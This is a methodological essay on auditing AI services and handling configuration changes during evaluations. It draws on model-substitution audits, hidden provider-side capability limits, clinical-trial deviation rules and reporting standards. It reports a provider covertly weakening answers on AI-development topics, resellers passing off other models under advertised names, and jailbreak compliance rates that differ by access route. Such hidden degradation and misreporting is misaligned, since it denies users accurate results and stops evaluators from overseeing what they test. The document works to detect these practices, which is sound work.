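In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reported that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said it strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behavior. The forum post's objections matter more for evaluation. It argued that users could not report false alarms they could not see, that Anthropic could have widened the safeguard without anyone outside noticing, and that safety researchers whose work resembles frontier development could not tell whether they were getting the model's full capability.

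By 11 June, Anthropic had apologized and announced the switch to a visible fallback. It said the change would start "this week", with server-side fallback on the API a few days later, so it is unclear exactly when each tester's access changed. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined its classifiers. The switch still helps evaluators, who can count interventions, including false positives, only when they are visible.

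### How 0.03% of traffic can be most of a benchmark

Suppose a provider handles 10 million requests a day, and 4,000 of them concern frontier AI development. A safeguard that affects 0.03% of traffic changes 3,000 answers a day. If all 3,000 are on that subject, the safeguard affects three quarters of the requests about it, and would affect roughly the same share of a benchmark made of similar requests. In a general 1,000-question benchmark that resembled ordinary traffic, it would affect fewer than one question on average.

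General scores from Fable 5's first days are therefore probably sound, but AI research scores from that period are doubtful. Organizations that test AI research ability are also more likely than most customers to have been among the 0.1% affected. The original passage included no figure for how much the safeguard weakened an answer, so readers cannot correct the affected scores.

### The auditing problem in formal terms

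An outsider who suspects such a change has to look for it in the answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, stated this as a statistical problem. A language model usually has many possible answers to a prompt, each with its own probability. Let P_spec(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the advertised model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and P_actual(*y* | *x*) the probability that the service gives it. The auditor tests a null hypothesis, which holds if the provider is honest, against an alternative:

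H₀: P_actual(*y* | *x*) = P_spec(*y* | *x*) for every prompt *x* in the set of interest

H₁: P_actual(*y* | *x*) ≠ P_spec(*y* | *x*) for some of those prompts

A false alarm rejects H₀ for an honest provider. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real change.

Providers may also replace only some answers. If they send a random share *s* of requests to another model, the answers come from a mixture:

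P_mixed(*y* | *x*) = (1 − *s*) × P_spec(*y* | *x*) + *s* × P_alt(*y* | *x*)

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls replacing every answer "substitution" and replacing only some "dilution". Dilution is harder to detect because most of the answers are genuine.

The choice of prompts limits what any audit can show. A test that uses only questions about recipes and history could find the two distributions equal even if the provider weakened every answer about training pipelines. The auditor also needs a trustworthy sample from P_spec. They can get one by running their own copy if the model's weights are public, or by using the developer's API if a reseller is selling access to a proprietary model. When the developer itself makes the change, as Anthropic did, outsiders can usually compare the new answers only with older ones.

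An honest host can also fail a test of strict equality. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment in which language models took a graduate economics exam, found that one OpenRouter host of the model DeepSeek R1 limited answers to 4,096 tokens and another to 16,000. Even with identical weights, a long chain of reasoning could be cut off at the first host and finish at the second.

### What each kind of test needs and misses

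| Test | What the auditor needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model its identity | Ordinary access | A related model, or one told to give another name |
| Comparing benchmark scores | A trusted score at the same settings | Small differences, or genuine answers given only to known test questions |
| Comparing output distributions | Many answers from the service and a reference | Dilution, and closely related models |
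| Comparing token probabilities | Probabilities from the API and a reference copy of the model | Any change at a provider that hides them |
| Hardware attestation | Special chips and the provider's cooperation | Anything outside the part that the chip vouches for |

Asking a model what it is works best for detecting a swap to another company's model. Cai and colleagues asked several open models identity questions 500 times each. The models gave at most the name of their family and developer, and direct questions about their size or numerical precision succeeded less than 5% of the time. In many cases, a hidden instruction to claim another identity also made the test fail. A wrong company name is therefore a useful clue, but the right name is weak evidence that the provider is being honest.

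Benchmark scores can look normal after a substitution. Hosts often save memory through quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Cai and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while a quantized version scored 77.8%. On GPQA Diamond, the quantized version scored higher, 33.2% against 29.6%.

Even a different model may score about as well on the chosen test. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found an unofficial reseller whose "GPT-4o-mini" answered like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. When they tested the two models directly, GPT-4o-mini scored 44.6% on GPQA and Qwen scored 42.9%. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, they scored 14.4% and 3.3%. An auditor who used only GPQA would have had little reason to suspect a substitution. A dishonest provider can also recognize questions from public benchmarks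 and send only those to the genuine model.

Tests of output distributions compare the answers themselves. In Model Equality Testing, the auditor collects answers to the same prompts from the service and from a reference, and measures how similar they are within each set and across the two. The auditor then shuffles the "service" and "reference" labels many times to see how large a difference would arise by chance. Cai and colleagues used this test on a mixture in which 20% of the answers came from a quantized model. The test flagged the mixture as different only about 5% of the time, the false-alarm rate they had allowed. For smaller models, it detected the quantized version less than 20% of the time even when that version gave every answer.

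The same kind of test can also flag hosts that have not swapped the model. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) cites a study in which a host served the right model but placed its own prompt ahead of the user's. In that setup, Model Equality Testing rejected the correct model 67% of the time, and a test based on ranking answers did so 53% of the time. These rejections are errors if the auditor wants to know only about the weights, but the added prompt is a real difference in the served system.

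Token probabilities are much more sensitive because they show how strongly a model favored each word, not just which word it chose. Cai and colleagues consider them the strongest software check, able to detect quantization and small version changes. In March 2025, however, OpenAI returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, and Anthropic returned no probabilities. An auditor also has to tolerate small differences caused by hardware and software. Even with deliberate randomness turned off, the text from commercial services never exactly matched the text from the researchers' own copies of two models over 100 prompts.

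Hardware attestation could avoid these statistical difficulties. The provider runs the model inside a protected part of a chip, called a trusted execution environment, and the chip signs a statement of which code and weights it loaded. In a test by Cai and colleagues on one Nvidia H100, running the model this way lowered throughput by 15.4% with a single request and by 2.9% with 64 requests at once. A commercial service usually handles many requests together, so the slowdown looks acceptable. Providers would still have to adopt the technology, and customers would have to trust the chip maker.

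Attestation might not have exposed Fable 5's hidden safeguard. If the signed program includes a classifier that weakens certain answers, the signature remains valid even when the classifier weakens an answer. Customers would learn that the program had not changed, but someone would have to read the program to find the classifier. If the provider ran the classifier outside the protected area, the signature would not cover it.

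### How many questions a benchmark audit takes

Suppose the advertised model would score 80% on a test, but the provider sends a random 10% of requests to a model that scores 70%. The expected score is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 70, or 79%, so the auditor has to detect a difference of one percentage point.

Assume that the auditor gives one set of questions to the service and another to a trusted reference, accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the change. The number of questions in each set is approximately:

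*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two expected scores, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk, and 0.84 to the 80% chance. With scores of 0.80 and 0.79, each set needs about 25,600 questions, or more than 51,000 in all.

| Share of requests diverted | Expected score | Questions per set |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 290 |
| 50% | 75% | 1,090 |
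| 25% | 77.5% | 4,200 |
| 10% | 79% | 25,600 |

The number of questions needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting a tenth of the diversion takes nearly a hundred times as many questions. A benchmark with 200 questions per set could reliably detect only drops of at least about 12 points.

Testing the service and the reference on the same questions helps, because easy and hard questions then affect both scores equally. If exactly one of the two is right on 10% of the questions, about 7,800 shared questions would be enough. When answers are sampled at random, the same model often answers the same question differently, so the actual reduction in questions may be smaller.

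The calculation applies when the provider diverts requests at random. If a classifier diverts only one subject, an auditor who tests that subject alone would see the full 10-point drop and need about 290 questions per set. A hidden change on a narrow topic can therefore be easier to find than a small random one, but only if the auditor guesses the topic and has reference results to compare against.

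### API-TAIL and the search for unusual answers

A test can need far fewer requests if it examines each answer instead of averaging scores. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, presented such a test for models with public weights. A provider that diverts 10% of requests leaves most answers normal but adds a few that the advertised model would have been unlikely to write. The auditor looks for those few in four steps:

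1. Send 200 different prompts to the service and save one answer to each.
2. Run a local copy of the advertised model to calculate how surprising each answer is. The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability, so unlikely words score high. The auditor subtracts the total that the model would be expected to produce and divides by the standard deviation, which gives a score *z* for the answer.
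3. Adjust for temperature, the setting that controls how random the word choices are. Hosts often leave it undisclosed, so the auditor uses the value at which the *z* scores add up as close to zero as possible.
4. Count the answers with *z* above 3, and raise the alarm if there are more than honest hosts would normally produce.

To set the limit in the last step, Mei and colleagues simulated honest hosts with 16 to 19 combinations of settings for each type of test. The limits ranged from five to eight unusual answers in 200. If a host diverts 10% of requests, about 20 of the 200 answers come from the substitute, so the test can detect this even if fewer than half of those 20 are unusual.

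The researchers tried the method on 26 ordinary endpoints (each one host's version of a model) for Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B. No endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. To measure how often the method caught real substitutions, they mixed in answers from six other models, which gave 16 combinations of substitute, advertised model and request type. When 10% of the answers came from the substitute, the test caught the change at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 combinations. Model Equality Testing and the ranking test, which the researchers adapted to the same conditions, detected none of these 10% substitutions. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took a few minutes on a graphics processor.

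These results are strong for a small budget, but they leave out some cases that matter to evaluators. The test did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, Qwen3.6-27B. For long answers from that model on its developer's own platform, the detection rate never exceeded 7%, even with a quarter of requests diverted and 400 requests in the audit. One host documents that it adds its own system prompt, and the test also flagged that host in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of those with long ones.

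API-TAIL requires auditors to run the advertised model themselves, so it cannot be used on Fable 5 or GPT-6. In their simulations, Mei and colleagues diverted requests at random, with prompts from general conversations, code and mathematics. Their figures don't apply to a classifier that reacts to a subject those prompts don't cover.

### What audits have found

Recent audits suggest that outright substitution is uncommon among the hosts on OpenRouter. Parikh tested 96 endpoints there in October 2026, using a method that doesn't need a model's weights. The auditor gives the model up to 96 prompts that call for a one-word answer, such as "Name a color", and compares the answers with profiles of 94 known models. In trials, the method identified the right model 92.5% of the time from 40 answers. The OpenRouter audit cost $7.20.

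Of the 96 endpoints, 92 matched the model they advertised. One of the other four was serving Google's Gemma 4 under the name of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Two independent signs supported the evidence from its one-word answers. Two of three replies named the model as Gemma 4, and OpenRouter billed three test messages at 20, 43 and 24 input tokens, which are Gemma 4's counts. The genuine Maverick's are 15, 40 and 21. The host told Parikh that it was serving Meta's official release, but did not address the token counts. OpenRouter had stopped listing the endpoint by 20 October.

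A single bad host can still affect many requests. On the day of the audit, Parikh also requested Llama 4 Maverick ten times without choosing a host, and four responses had the Gemma endpoint's token counts. Ten requests are too few for a precise rate, but a benchmark run through the default route that day could have largely tested Gemma 4.

The other three mismatches show why a failed check does not prove fraud. One host of Kimi K2.5 was probably serving the right model with reasoning turned off. The other two cases remain unresolved. One was Mistral's own API, which may have been serving a newer release under an older name or may only have added a short prompt.

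Added prompts were common even when the correct model was served. OpenRouter billed 1,247 input tokens for a one-line question to Grok 4.7, compared with 12 for the same question to GPT-4o. GPT-5.5 and four other models correctly gave the current date, although Parikh had not supplied it and the bill included no extra tokens. Comparing token bills is an easy way to find hidden text, but a normal bill does not rule it out.

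The problem is much worse among unofficial resellers. Zhang and colleagues identified 17 services that sell access to well-known models without documenting where their answers come from, and found them in the code of 187 research papers. They audited three of the services in depth. Eleven of 24 endpoints failed an identity test, and three more gave answers unusually far from those of the official model. To check the identity test, the researchers built six endpoints, three that served the model they claimed to and three that did not. The test raised false alarms 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions.

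An endpoint could also pass the identity test and still perform badly. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google's API but about 37% through each of the three resellers, although the test identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash in all three cases. The researchers could not establish the cause.

Safety results also differed by route. In one set of jailbreak tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a harmfulness score of 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers, so a safety assessor who used a reseller would have underestimated the risk. Under another attack, GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 through one reseller and 0.02 through the official route, both very low.

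A smaller test suggests that safety can also differ between better-known routes. In June 2026, one researcher sent the same 100 harmful requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview through OpenRouter and through Google's own API. A panel of eleven AI graders judged that the model complied with 57% of them through OpenRouter and 12% through Google. By a simpler automatic measure, the compliance rate through OpenRouter fell from 57% to 19% over twelve days, while the model's dated version name stayed the same.

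Random variation in 100 answers is roughly 10 points either way, so chance alone is unlikely to explain either difference. But the test covered one model, mostly with a single attempt at each request, and the researcher could not tell which company's systems caused the differences. The results appeared in a forum post that carries a moderation notice about AI-written text. The reseller audit is better evidence that safety scores can depend on the route, because the researchers tested several models, averaged three trials and used the official APIs as a baseline. Neither study shows how often this happens on the routes most customers use.

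### Following up an alarm

When substitution is rare, even a fairly accurate test gives mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 endpoints serve the wrong model, and an auditor checks them all with a test that has a 3% false-alarm rate and a 5% miss rate. The test would flag about 9.5 of the 10 endpoints serving the wrong model and about 30 of the 990 serving the right one. Only about a quarter of the flagged endpoints would be serving the wrong model.

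An auditor should therefore repeat a failed check before drawing conclusions. Parikh retested the four mismatched endpoints on a later day, and once more with a custom system prompt, which often replaces one added by the host. For Kimi K2.5, the custom prompt removed an excess of 18 billed tokens, which suggested that the host had been adding a default prompt. The answers still didn't match, so the default prompt didn't fully explain the mismatch. Turning reasoning off at the other hosts then made their answers match those of the suspect endpoint. An auditor can also compare a route with itself to see how much the answers vary when nothing has changed.

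These methods help less with a hidden safeguard in a developer's own model, because testers have no copy known to lack the safeguard. A tester could instead compare the suspect subject with a similar one, using a second model as a baseline. Suppose Fable 5 scores 85% on ordinary programming and 72% on building training pipelines, while Opus 4.8 scores 70% on both. Fable 5's lead shrinks from 15 points to 2. With about 350 questions for each model on each subject, the tester could detect a change of that size under the same 5% and 80% conditions as before. The change would be a good reason to question Anthropic, but Fable 5 might just be no better than Opus 4.8 at building training pipelines.

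## Handling configuration changes during and after a test

A tester may learn of a change from an audit, a log or the provider's announcement, often after some of the results are in. The tester must then decide whether those results still answer the question the test was meant to answer. Medical researchers face a similar decision when part of a trial doesn't go as planned, and regulators have set out how they should handle it.

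### Deviations and amendments in clinical trials

Before a clinical trial starts, researchers write a protocol that sets out its design, participants, procedures and statistical analysis. ICH defines a protocol deviation as "any change, divergence, or departure from the study design or procedures" in that protocol. The US regulator, the FDA, adopted this definition in *Protocol Deviations for Clinical Investigations of Drugs, Biological Products, and Devices* (2024), which it still listed as a draft in August 2026.

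Most deviations are accidents discovered later, for example when a monitor visits a hospital and finds that staff skipped a test. The FDA wants deliberate deviations to be rare, because a good protocol already allows for ordinary variation, such as an appointment a few days late.

A deviation is "important" if it might significantly affect the completeness, accuracy or reliability of the data, or the participants' rights, safety or well-being. The FDA's examples include giving a patient the wrong drug or dose, enrolling people who don't meet key criteria, and failing to collect data on the main outcome. A visit slightly outside its planned window is usually not important. The FDA recommends that the protocol list the important kinds in advance, though researchers can update the list as data come in. Small deviations can add up, so the sponsor (the organization responsible for the trial) should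 review their types and numbers and reclassify them if necessary.

The FDA also warns against counting too many faults as deviations. A missing signature on a hospital's staff list should be corrected, but it is not a deviation if the protocol never required the signature. Counting such faults would inflate the total and make serious deviations harder to find.

An amendment is a documented change to the protocol. Normally an ethics board approves it before the researchers act on it. If they act first, the FDA treats the change as a deviation. A good reason, such as protecting patients from immediate danger, can justify the change, but the researchers still have to report it as a deviation.

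The European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes the current international rules for clinical trials as *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026). The FDA (2025) has also issued E6(R3) as final guidance. Under these rules, the doctors who run a trial document every deviation, explain the important ones and take steps to prevent a repeat. The sponsor sets acceptable ranges in advance for the risks that matter most. If a result falls outside its range, the sponsor checks for a systematic problem and reports what it finds.

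For the final report, the FDA asks sponsors to discuss important deviations in the main text and list the affected participants. Sponsors also submit every deviation as data, with a field that marks the important ones. Researchers can then run a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the main calculation under different assumptions, for example without the affected participants. If the conclusion changes, then it depends on how the researchers treated the deviation. Leaving participants out can itself create a false effect, as in the earlier per-protocol example, so researchers should report this analysis alongside the main result.

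### A procedure for AI tests

An evaluator can follow the same steps, starting with a written plan. The plan should state the estimand, the settings to be logged, the number of attempts, the token limit and the rules for retries. It should also state the claim that the result is meant to support, because whether a deviation matters depends on that claim. Saving the plan somewhere that records the date shows that it came before the results. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, propose a standard record for published AI evaluations, but leave commitments made before a run to linked systems such as preregistration. An evaluator who uses their format therefore still needs a separate dated plan.

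The tasks should run in random order. Suppose a benchmark has 100 programming tasks followed by 100 biology tasks, and the provider updates a classifier halfway through. Every biology result then comes from the new configuration, and the evaluator can't separate the effect of the update from the difference between the subjects. In random order, about half of the tasks in each subject would run before the update and half after.

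Acceptable ranges also work well for AI tests. Suppose a pilot run had a fallback rate of 8%, and the evaluator checks every batch of 50 tasks against a limit of nine fallbacks. If the rate stayed at 8%, a batch would reach that limit less than 2% of the time. If an update raised the rate to 25%, about 90% of batches would reach it. The evaluator could then pause after 50 or 100 tasks instead of finding the problem at the end.

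For each departure from the plan, the log should include:

- what changed, and the cause if the evaluator knows it
- when the change began and ended, and when someone noticed it
- which tasks it affected
- who decided what to do, and whether that person had seen any scores

AI evaluators seldom have an ethics board to approve amendments to a test plan, but a colleague who hasn't seen the scores can do part of that review. If a provider announces on Monday that a classifier will change on Thursday, the evaluator can amend the plan and finish testing by Wednesday. If the evaluator doesn't learn of the change until Friday, they have to report it as a deviation from the plan.

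The evaluator should then judge whether the departure could change the conclusion. Simple bounds are often enough. Suppose a harness runs 12 of 400 tasks with too low a token limit, and the model passes 300 of the other 388. With the right limit, the model would have scored between 75% (failing all 12) and 78% (passing all 12). The evaluator can still claim that the model scores above 70%, but should rerun the 12 tasks before claiming that it beats a rival with 76%.

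A rerun has to cover every affected task, including those the model passed. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of passing each of 100 tasks. If the evaluator reruns only the 40 or so failures, about 24 of them will pass on the second attempt, and the score will rise from about 60% to about 84% with no change in the model.

The table classifies six common events.

| What happened | Is it a deviation? | Is it important? | Response |
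|---|---|---|---|
| The provider updates a classifier mid-run | Yes, if the plan names a fixed configuration | Usually, if the tasks touch the classifier's subjects | Split the results at the update and rerun the earlier tasks |
| The harness retries a request after a refusal | Only if the plan doesn't allow it | Yes, if refusals affect the score | Score the first attempt and report the retries separately |
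| The tester raises the token limit after 50 tasks | Yes | Yes, if any answer reached the old limit | Rerun the tasks that reached it |
| A classifier passes a task to the fallback model named in the plan | No, it is an intercurrent event | Does not apply | Score it as planned |
| An outage delays 20 tasks by a day | Yes, if the plan fixed the dates | Rarely, if the configuration stayed the same | Log it |
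| The tester drops three faulty tasks after seeing the scores | Yes | Yes, because the scores may have influenced the choice | Report the score with and without them |

Some of these answers depend on what the evaluator wants to estimate. An evaluator who wants to know what the public received in August can define the system as "Fable 5 as served during August", which makes an update on 6 August part of what the test measures. But the evaluator has to choose that definition before the update, because choosing it afterwards would be an easy way to hide an awkward deviation. The answer about the token limit also changes if the harness gives the model its token limit. The limit can then affect short answers too, so the evaluator needs to rerun all 50 early tasks.

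### The setup error in the GPT-6 Astra test

A government test from December 2026 contains a clear example of a published deviation. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes attacks by OpenAI models on a simulated company network. The network had stronger security than one AISI had used earlier, and AISI had not planted a way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, but a setup error had given it extra starting access.

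AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, which was part of the design because the test measured what the models can do without them. The extra access was a deviation from the design, and probably an important one, because an attacker's starting point partly determines how hard the attack is.

AISI disclosed the error but kept its main conclusion, that the models could break into a more secure network without human help. Keeping it seems right, since the models still had to find a route that nobody had planted. The error matters more for narrower claims, such as that an attacker with only the planned access would always succeed. All 12 attempts succeeded, which puts the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the success rate at about 74%, but this applies only to attacks that begin with the extra access. More runs with the same error would narrow the interval but would not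 show how often attacks succeed with only the planned access.

A few runs from the planned starting point would show whether the extra access mattered. They would not cost much, since Thesis9 puts the quickest run at 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. AISI could also search the logs for runs in which the model never used the extra access. The error could explain why the newer models succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol failed only if GPT-5.6 Sol did not have the same access.

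In the abstract of its full report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI mentions the disabled safeguards but not the setup error. ICH sets a stricter standard for trial reports in EMA's *E3*, a set of questions and answers. ICH asks that the synopsis include important deviations, because some readers will use it on its own. AISI could have met that standard by adding one sentence to its abstract.

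### Fable 5 from June to August 2026

A configuration change after a test can make the result out of date, even if the evaluator followed the plan and the result was correct when published. Fable 5 changed several times in its first two months under the same name.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch, with almost all biology requests blocked and Opus 4.8 as the fallback |
| 11 June | Anthropic announces a visible fallback in place of the hidden safeguard on AI development |
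| 1 July | Relaunch, with a new cybersecurity classifier |
| By 7 August | Opus 5 replaces Opus 4.8 as the fallback for biology |
| 6 August | A narrower biology classifier on Anthropic's own services |

The relaunch came after the US government forced a withdrawal in June, as Lawfare reported in October. According to Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*, the new cybersecurity classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before and sends them to Opus 4.8.

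In August, Anthropic made the opposite kind of change for biology. It had rewritten the rules for what the biology classifier should catch, then retrained the classifier on new data. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks across Anthropic's products. By then, flagged biology requests went to Opus 5, but Anthropic did not say in the announcement when it had switched to that model. An evaluator who tested biology in July would therefore need route records to know which fallback model had answered.

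The 85% figure would be a poor guide to the update's effect on a professional biology benchmark. The update mainly helped with everyday questions, such as how to interpret lab results. Anthropic still blocked requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, and said that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research. The update might therefore greatly change the results of a test of patients' questions but barely affect those of a drug design test.

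The choice of score also determines how large the change looks. In an invented biology test, Fable 5 handed over 60% of the tasks in June. It passed 80% of the tasks it kept, and Opus 4.8 passed 60% of the tasks handed over to it. The as-served score was 68%, and the refusal-as-failure score was 32%. Suppose the update cuts handovers by 85%, to 9% of tasks, while the weights and pass rates stay the same. The as-served score rises to about 78% and the refusal-as-failure score to about 73%. Replacing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 would then affect only the as-served score.

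Anthropic applied the August update to its apps and its own developer platform on 6 August, with Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry to follow. For a time, two evaluators on different platforms could have tested Fable 5 on the same day with different biology classifiers.

### Mercor's tests before and after the relaunch

Mercor, a company that makes benchmarks of professional work, tested Fable 5 in June and again after the relaunch. Its APEX-SWE benchmark covers two categories of software engineering, "integration" (building and connecting systems) and "observability" (finding faults from the records software produces as it runs). APEX-Agents covers work in law, banking and consulting. Each score below is the share of tasks the model passed on a single attempt.

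| Test | June | After the relaunch | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, observability | 69.67% | 50.33% | −19.3 |
| APEX-SWE, integration | 61.33% | 59.33% | −2.0 |
| APEX-SWE, overall | 65.5% | 54.8% | −10.7 |
| APEX-Agents | 43.6% | 43.3% | −0.3 |

Mercor attributes the drop to the new classifier. The pattern fits, because almost all the loss is in debugging, which the classifier often flags, while office work stayed the same. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) gives a margin of error of 6.2 points for the overall June score. If each category has half the tasks, its margin would be about 9 points, and the margin for a difference between two such scores would be about 12. The 19.3-point drop in observability is well outside that margin, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 2-point drop in integration could easily be.

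However, the classifier may not account for the whole drop. Mercor ran its first test before the public launch, so the safeguards on that version may have differed from those customers got in June. Mercor gives no fallback rate in its post. If only fallbacks caused the drop, they must have affected at least 19% of the observability attempts, because each fallback can remove at most one pass. The rate could be much higher, because Opus 4.8 itself scored about 44% on observability in June. If the diverted tasks were typical of the category and Opus 4.8 did as well on them as it does alone, about three quarters of all observability attempts would have had to fall back to produce a score of 50.33%.

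The drop matters to a buyer whatever its cause. In June, Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 26 points on observability, and after the relaunch it led by about 7. A company that had chosen Fable 5 for debugging because of the June score would have lost most of that advantage within a month.

In the APEX-Agents comparison, Mercor's figures for the original model changed between the two posts, and neither post explains why. In June, Mercor reported a score of 45.0%, with an average of 924,000 tokens and 22.6 steps per run. In the later post, it gave the original result as 43.6%, with about 1.37 million tokens and 14.3 steps. Mercor may have changed its harness or its way of counting and then recalculated the June figures. The relaunched model's score is about the same as either baseline, since even the 1.7-point drop from the June score is within the margin of error. But the token comparison depends on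 the baseline. Mercor reported that the relaunched model used about 1.29 million tokens per run, 6% fewer than the revised figure, but this is 40% more than the June figure. With a dated note on the new baseline, readers would have known which comparison to trust.

### The misrouted requests of 2025

Providers also change a served system by accident. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published by Anthropic in September 2025, describes three faults that had degraded some of Claude's answers over the previous weeks. One fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for a version with a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). It began on 5 August and initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change to how Anthropic balanced traffic on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

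The fault tended to persist within a conversation because later messages usually went to the same wrong server. About 30% of Claude Code users in that period had at least one message misrouted. A long agent task would have been at similar risk, and one misrouted task could contain many degraded answers.

An evaluator at the time would have had trouble noticing the misrouting, because the requested model had not changed and no fallback or refusal occurred. If misrouted answers scored 10 points lower than normal ones, a test run in the worst hour would have lost only 1.6 points, and one run in early August less than a tenth of a point. Anthropic reported that its own evaluations had not captured the problem users were describing.

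Evaluators who had tested Sonnet 4 in August therefore learned of the deviation weeks later, from the postmortem. Those who had saved their request times could compare them with the published dates and rerun the tasks from the worst days, but anyone with just a total score could only add a warning to it.

### When to test again

Evaluators can list in the original plan which changes will trigger a retest. This avoids the expense of retesting after every announcement, and it avoids missing the changes described above, none of which come with a new model name.

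| Trigger | Minimum response |
|---|---|
| The provider releases new weights or points the name to a new version | Full retest |
| A classifier or fallback model changes | Rerun a sample from the subjects it covers, and a smaller one from other subjects |
| The system prompt, default effort or available tools change | Rerun a sample of all tasks |
| The tester changes the harness | Rerun a sample of all tasks |
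| The tester changes the grader | Grade the saved answers again |
| The fallback rate leaves its planned range | Check the route records, then rerun a sample |
| The provider reports a fault that overlaps with the test dates | Rerun the affected tasks |
| A fixed period, such as three months, passes without a trigger | Rerun a sample of all tasks, in case the system has changed behind a fixed version name |

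How urgently a test needs repeating depends on the claim it supports. The July classifier made Fable 5 less useful for debugging, so a buyer had reason to retest at once. A safety assessor who had found the June version acceptable had less reason to worry, because the new classifier blocks more, though it may also have new gaps. The August update made more of Fable 5's biology capabilities available to the public. The assessor would need to check that the new boundary still stops dangerous requests, but a customer who never asks about biology could ignore the update.

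### A bridging test with a worked sample size

A bridging test reruns a fixed sample of tasks on the old and new configurations to find out whether an earlier result still applies. As when comparing two models on the same tasks, only the tasks with different results carry information about the change. Let *d* be the share of tasks that pass on exactly one of the two configurations, and *δ* the smallest change in the score that would matter. With the same 5% and 80% conditions as in the audits above, the number of tasks is approximately:

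*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *d* ÷ *δ*²

If a change of 10 points would matter and *d* is 20%, the test needs 7.84 × 0.2 ÷ 0.01, or about 157 tasks. With 160 tasks, the evaluator makes 320 runs, or 160 if usable results from the old configuration already exist. Detecting a change of 5 points would take about 630 tasks, which for many benchmarks is no fewer than a full retest would use.

The evaluator can estimate *d* by running a few dozen tasks twice on the old configuration and finding the share that pass in only one of the two runs. The estimate should be somewhat higher than that share, since a real change adds disagreements.

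Suppose 24 of the 160 tasks pass only on the old configuration and 8 pass only on the new one. The new configuration then passes 16 fewer tasks, a drop of 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 17 points. This is good evidence that the score dropped, but it gives only a rough estimate of how much, so the evaluator should stop quoting the old score and rerun the full test.

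If the disagreements split 16 to 16, the measured change is zero, but the interval runs from about −7 to +7 points. The evaluator can rule out a drop of 10 points but not one of 5. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way would require about 310 tasks. The plan should therefore state the largest change the evaluator will accept, and the old score should carry over only if the whole interval falls within that limit.

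As in an audit, testing only the affected subject takes far fewer tasks. If *d* was 30% in Mercor's tests, detecting the 10.7-point drop on APEX-SWE as a whole would take about 207 tasks, compared with 63 for the 19.3-point drop on observability alone. The provider usually announces which subject a classifier covers, so the evaluator usually knows which one to test. It still helps to include a few tasks from other subjects, because they may trigger the classifier even if its makers didn't intend them to.

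The evaluator should draw the sample of tasks to rerun before looking at the results. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of passing each task, and the evaluator picks 100 tasks that the model passed the first time. The model will pass about 70 of them on the rerun, which looks like a 30-point drop even if nothing has changed.

The biggest practical difficulty is that the old configuration may no longer exist. The simplest solution is to choose the bridging sample during the original test, run it several times and save the raw answers for later comparison. If the grader has since changed, the same grader can then score both the old and new answers. Occasionally a provider still runs the old version somewhere. In August 2026, an evaluator could have compared Fable 5's new biology classifier on Anthropic's platform with the old one on a cloud service that had yet to switch. The two hosts might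 differ in other ways, so the sample should include some tasks that the biology classifier would not affect. If the scores on those tasks also differ, something other than the classifier is causing that difference.

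## What an evaluation report should disclose

An evaluator who wants to relate an old result to a new configuration has to know what the original tester ran, and the published report is often the only record left. Readers of drug trial reports have the same difficulty. In 1996 a group of trial specialists published CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), a list of the facts that every report of a randomized trial should include. Many medical journals now endorse it.

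### CONSORT and its flow diagram

In *CONSORT 2025 statement*, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) present the current version of CONSORT, which has 30 items and a diagram. They surveyed 317 people, most of them specialists in research methods, and then discussed the items with 30 invited experts. CONSORT covers only reporting, so the report of a poor trial can still follow it perfectly.

Several items carry over easily to AI tests. Authors should report:

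- important changes after the trial began, with the reasons (item 10)
- the planned treatment, in enough detail for someone else to repeat it (item 13)
- which participants each analysis includes, and in which group (item 21b)
- the treatment as patients actually received it, and any other care they had (item 24)
- the number of participants behind each result (item 26)

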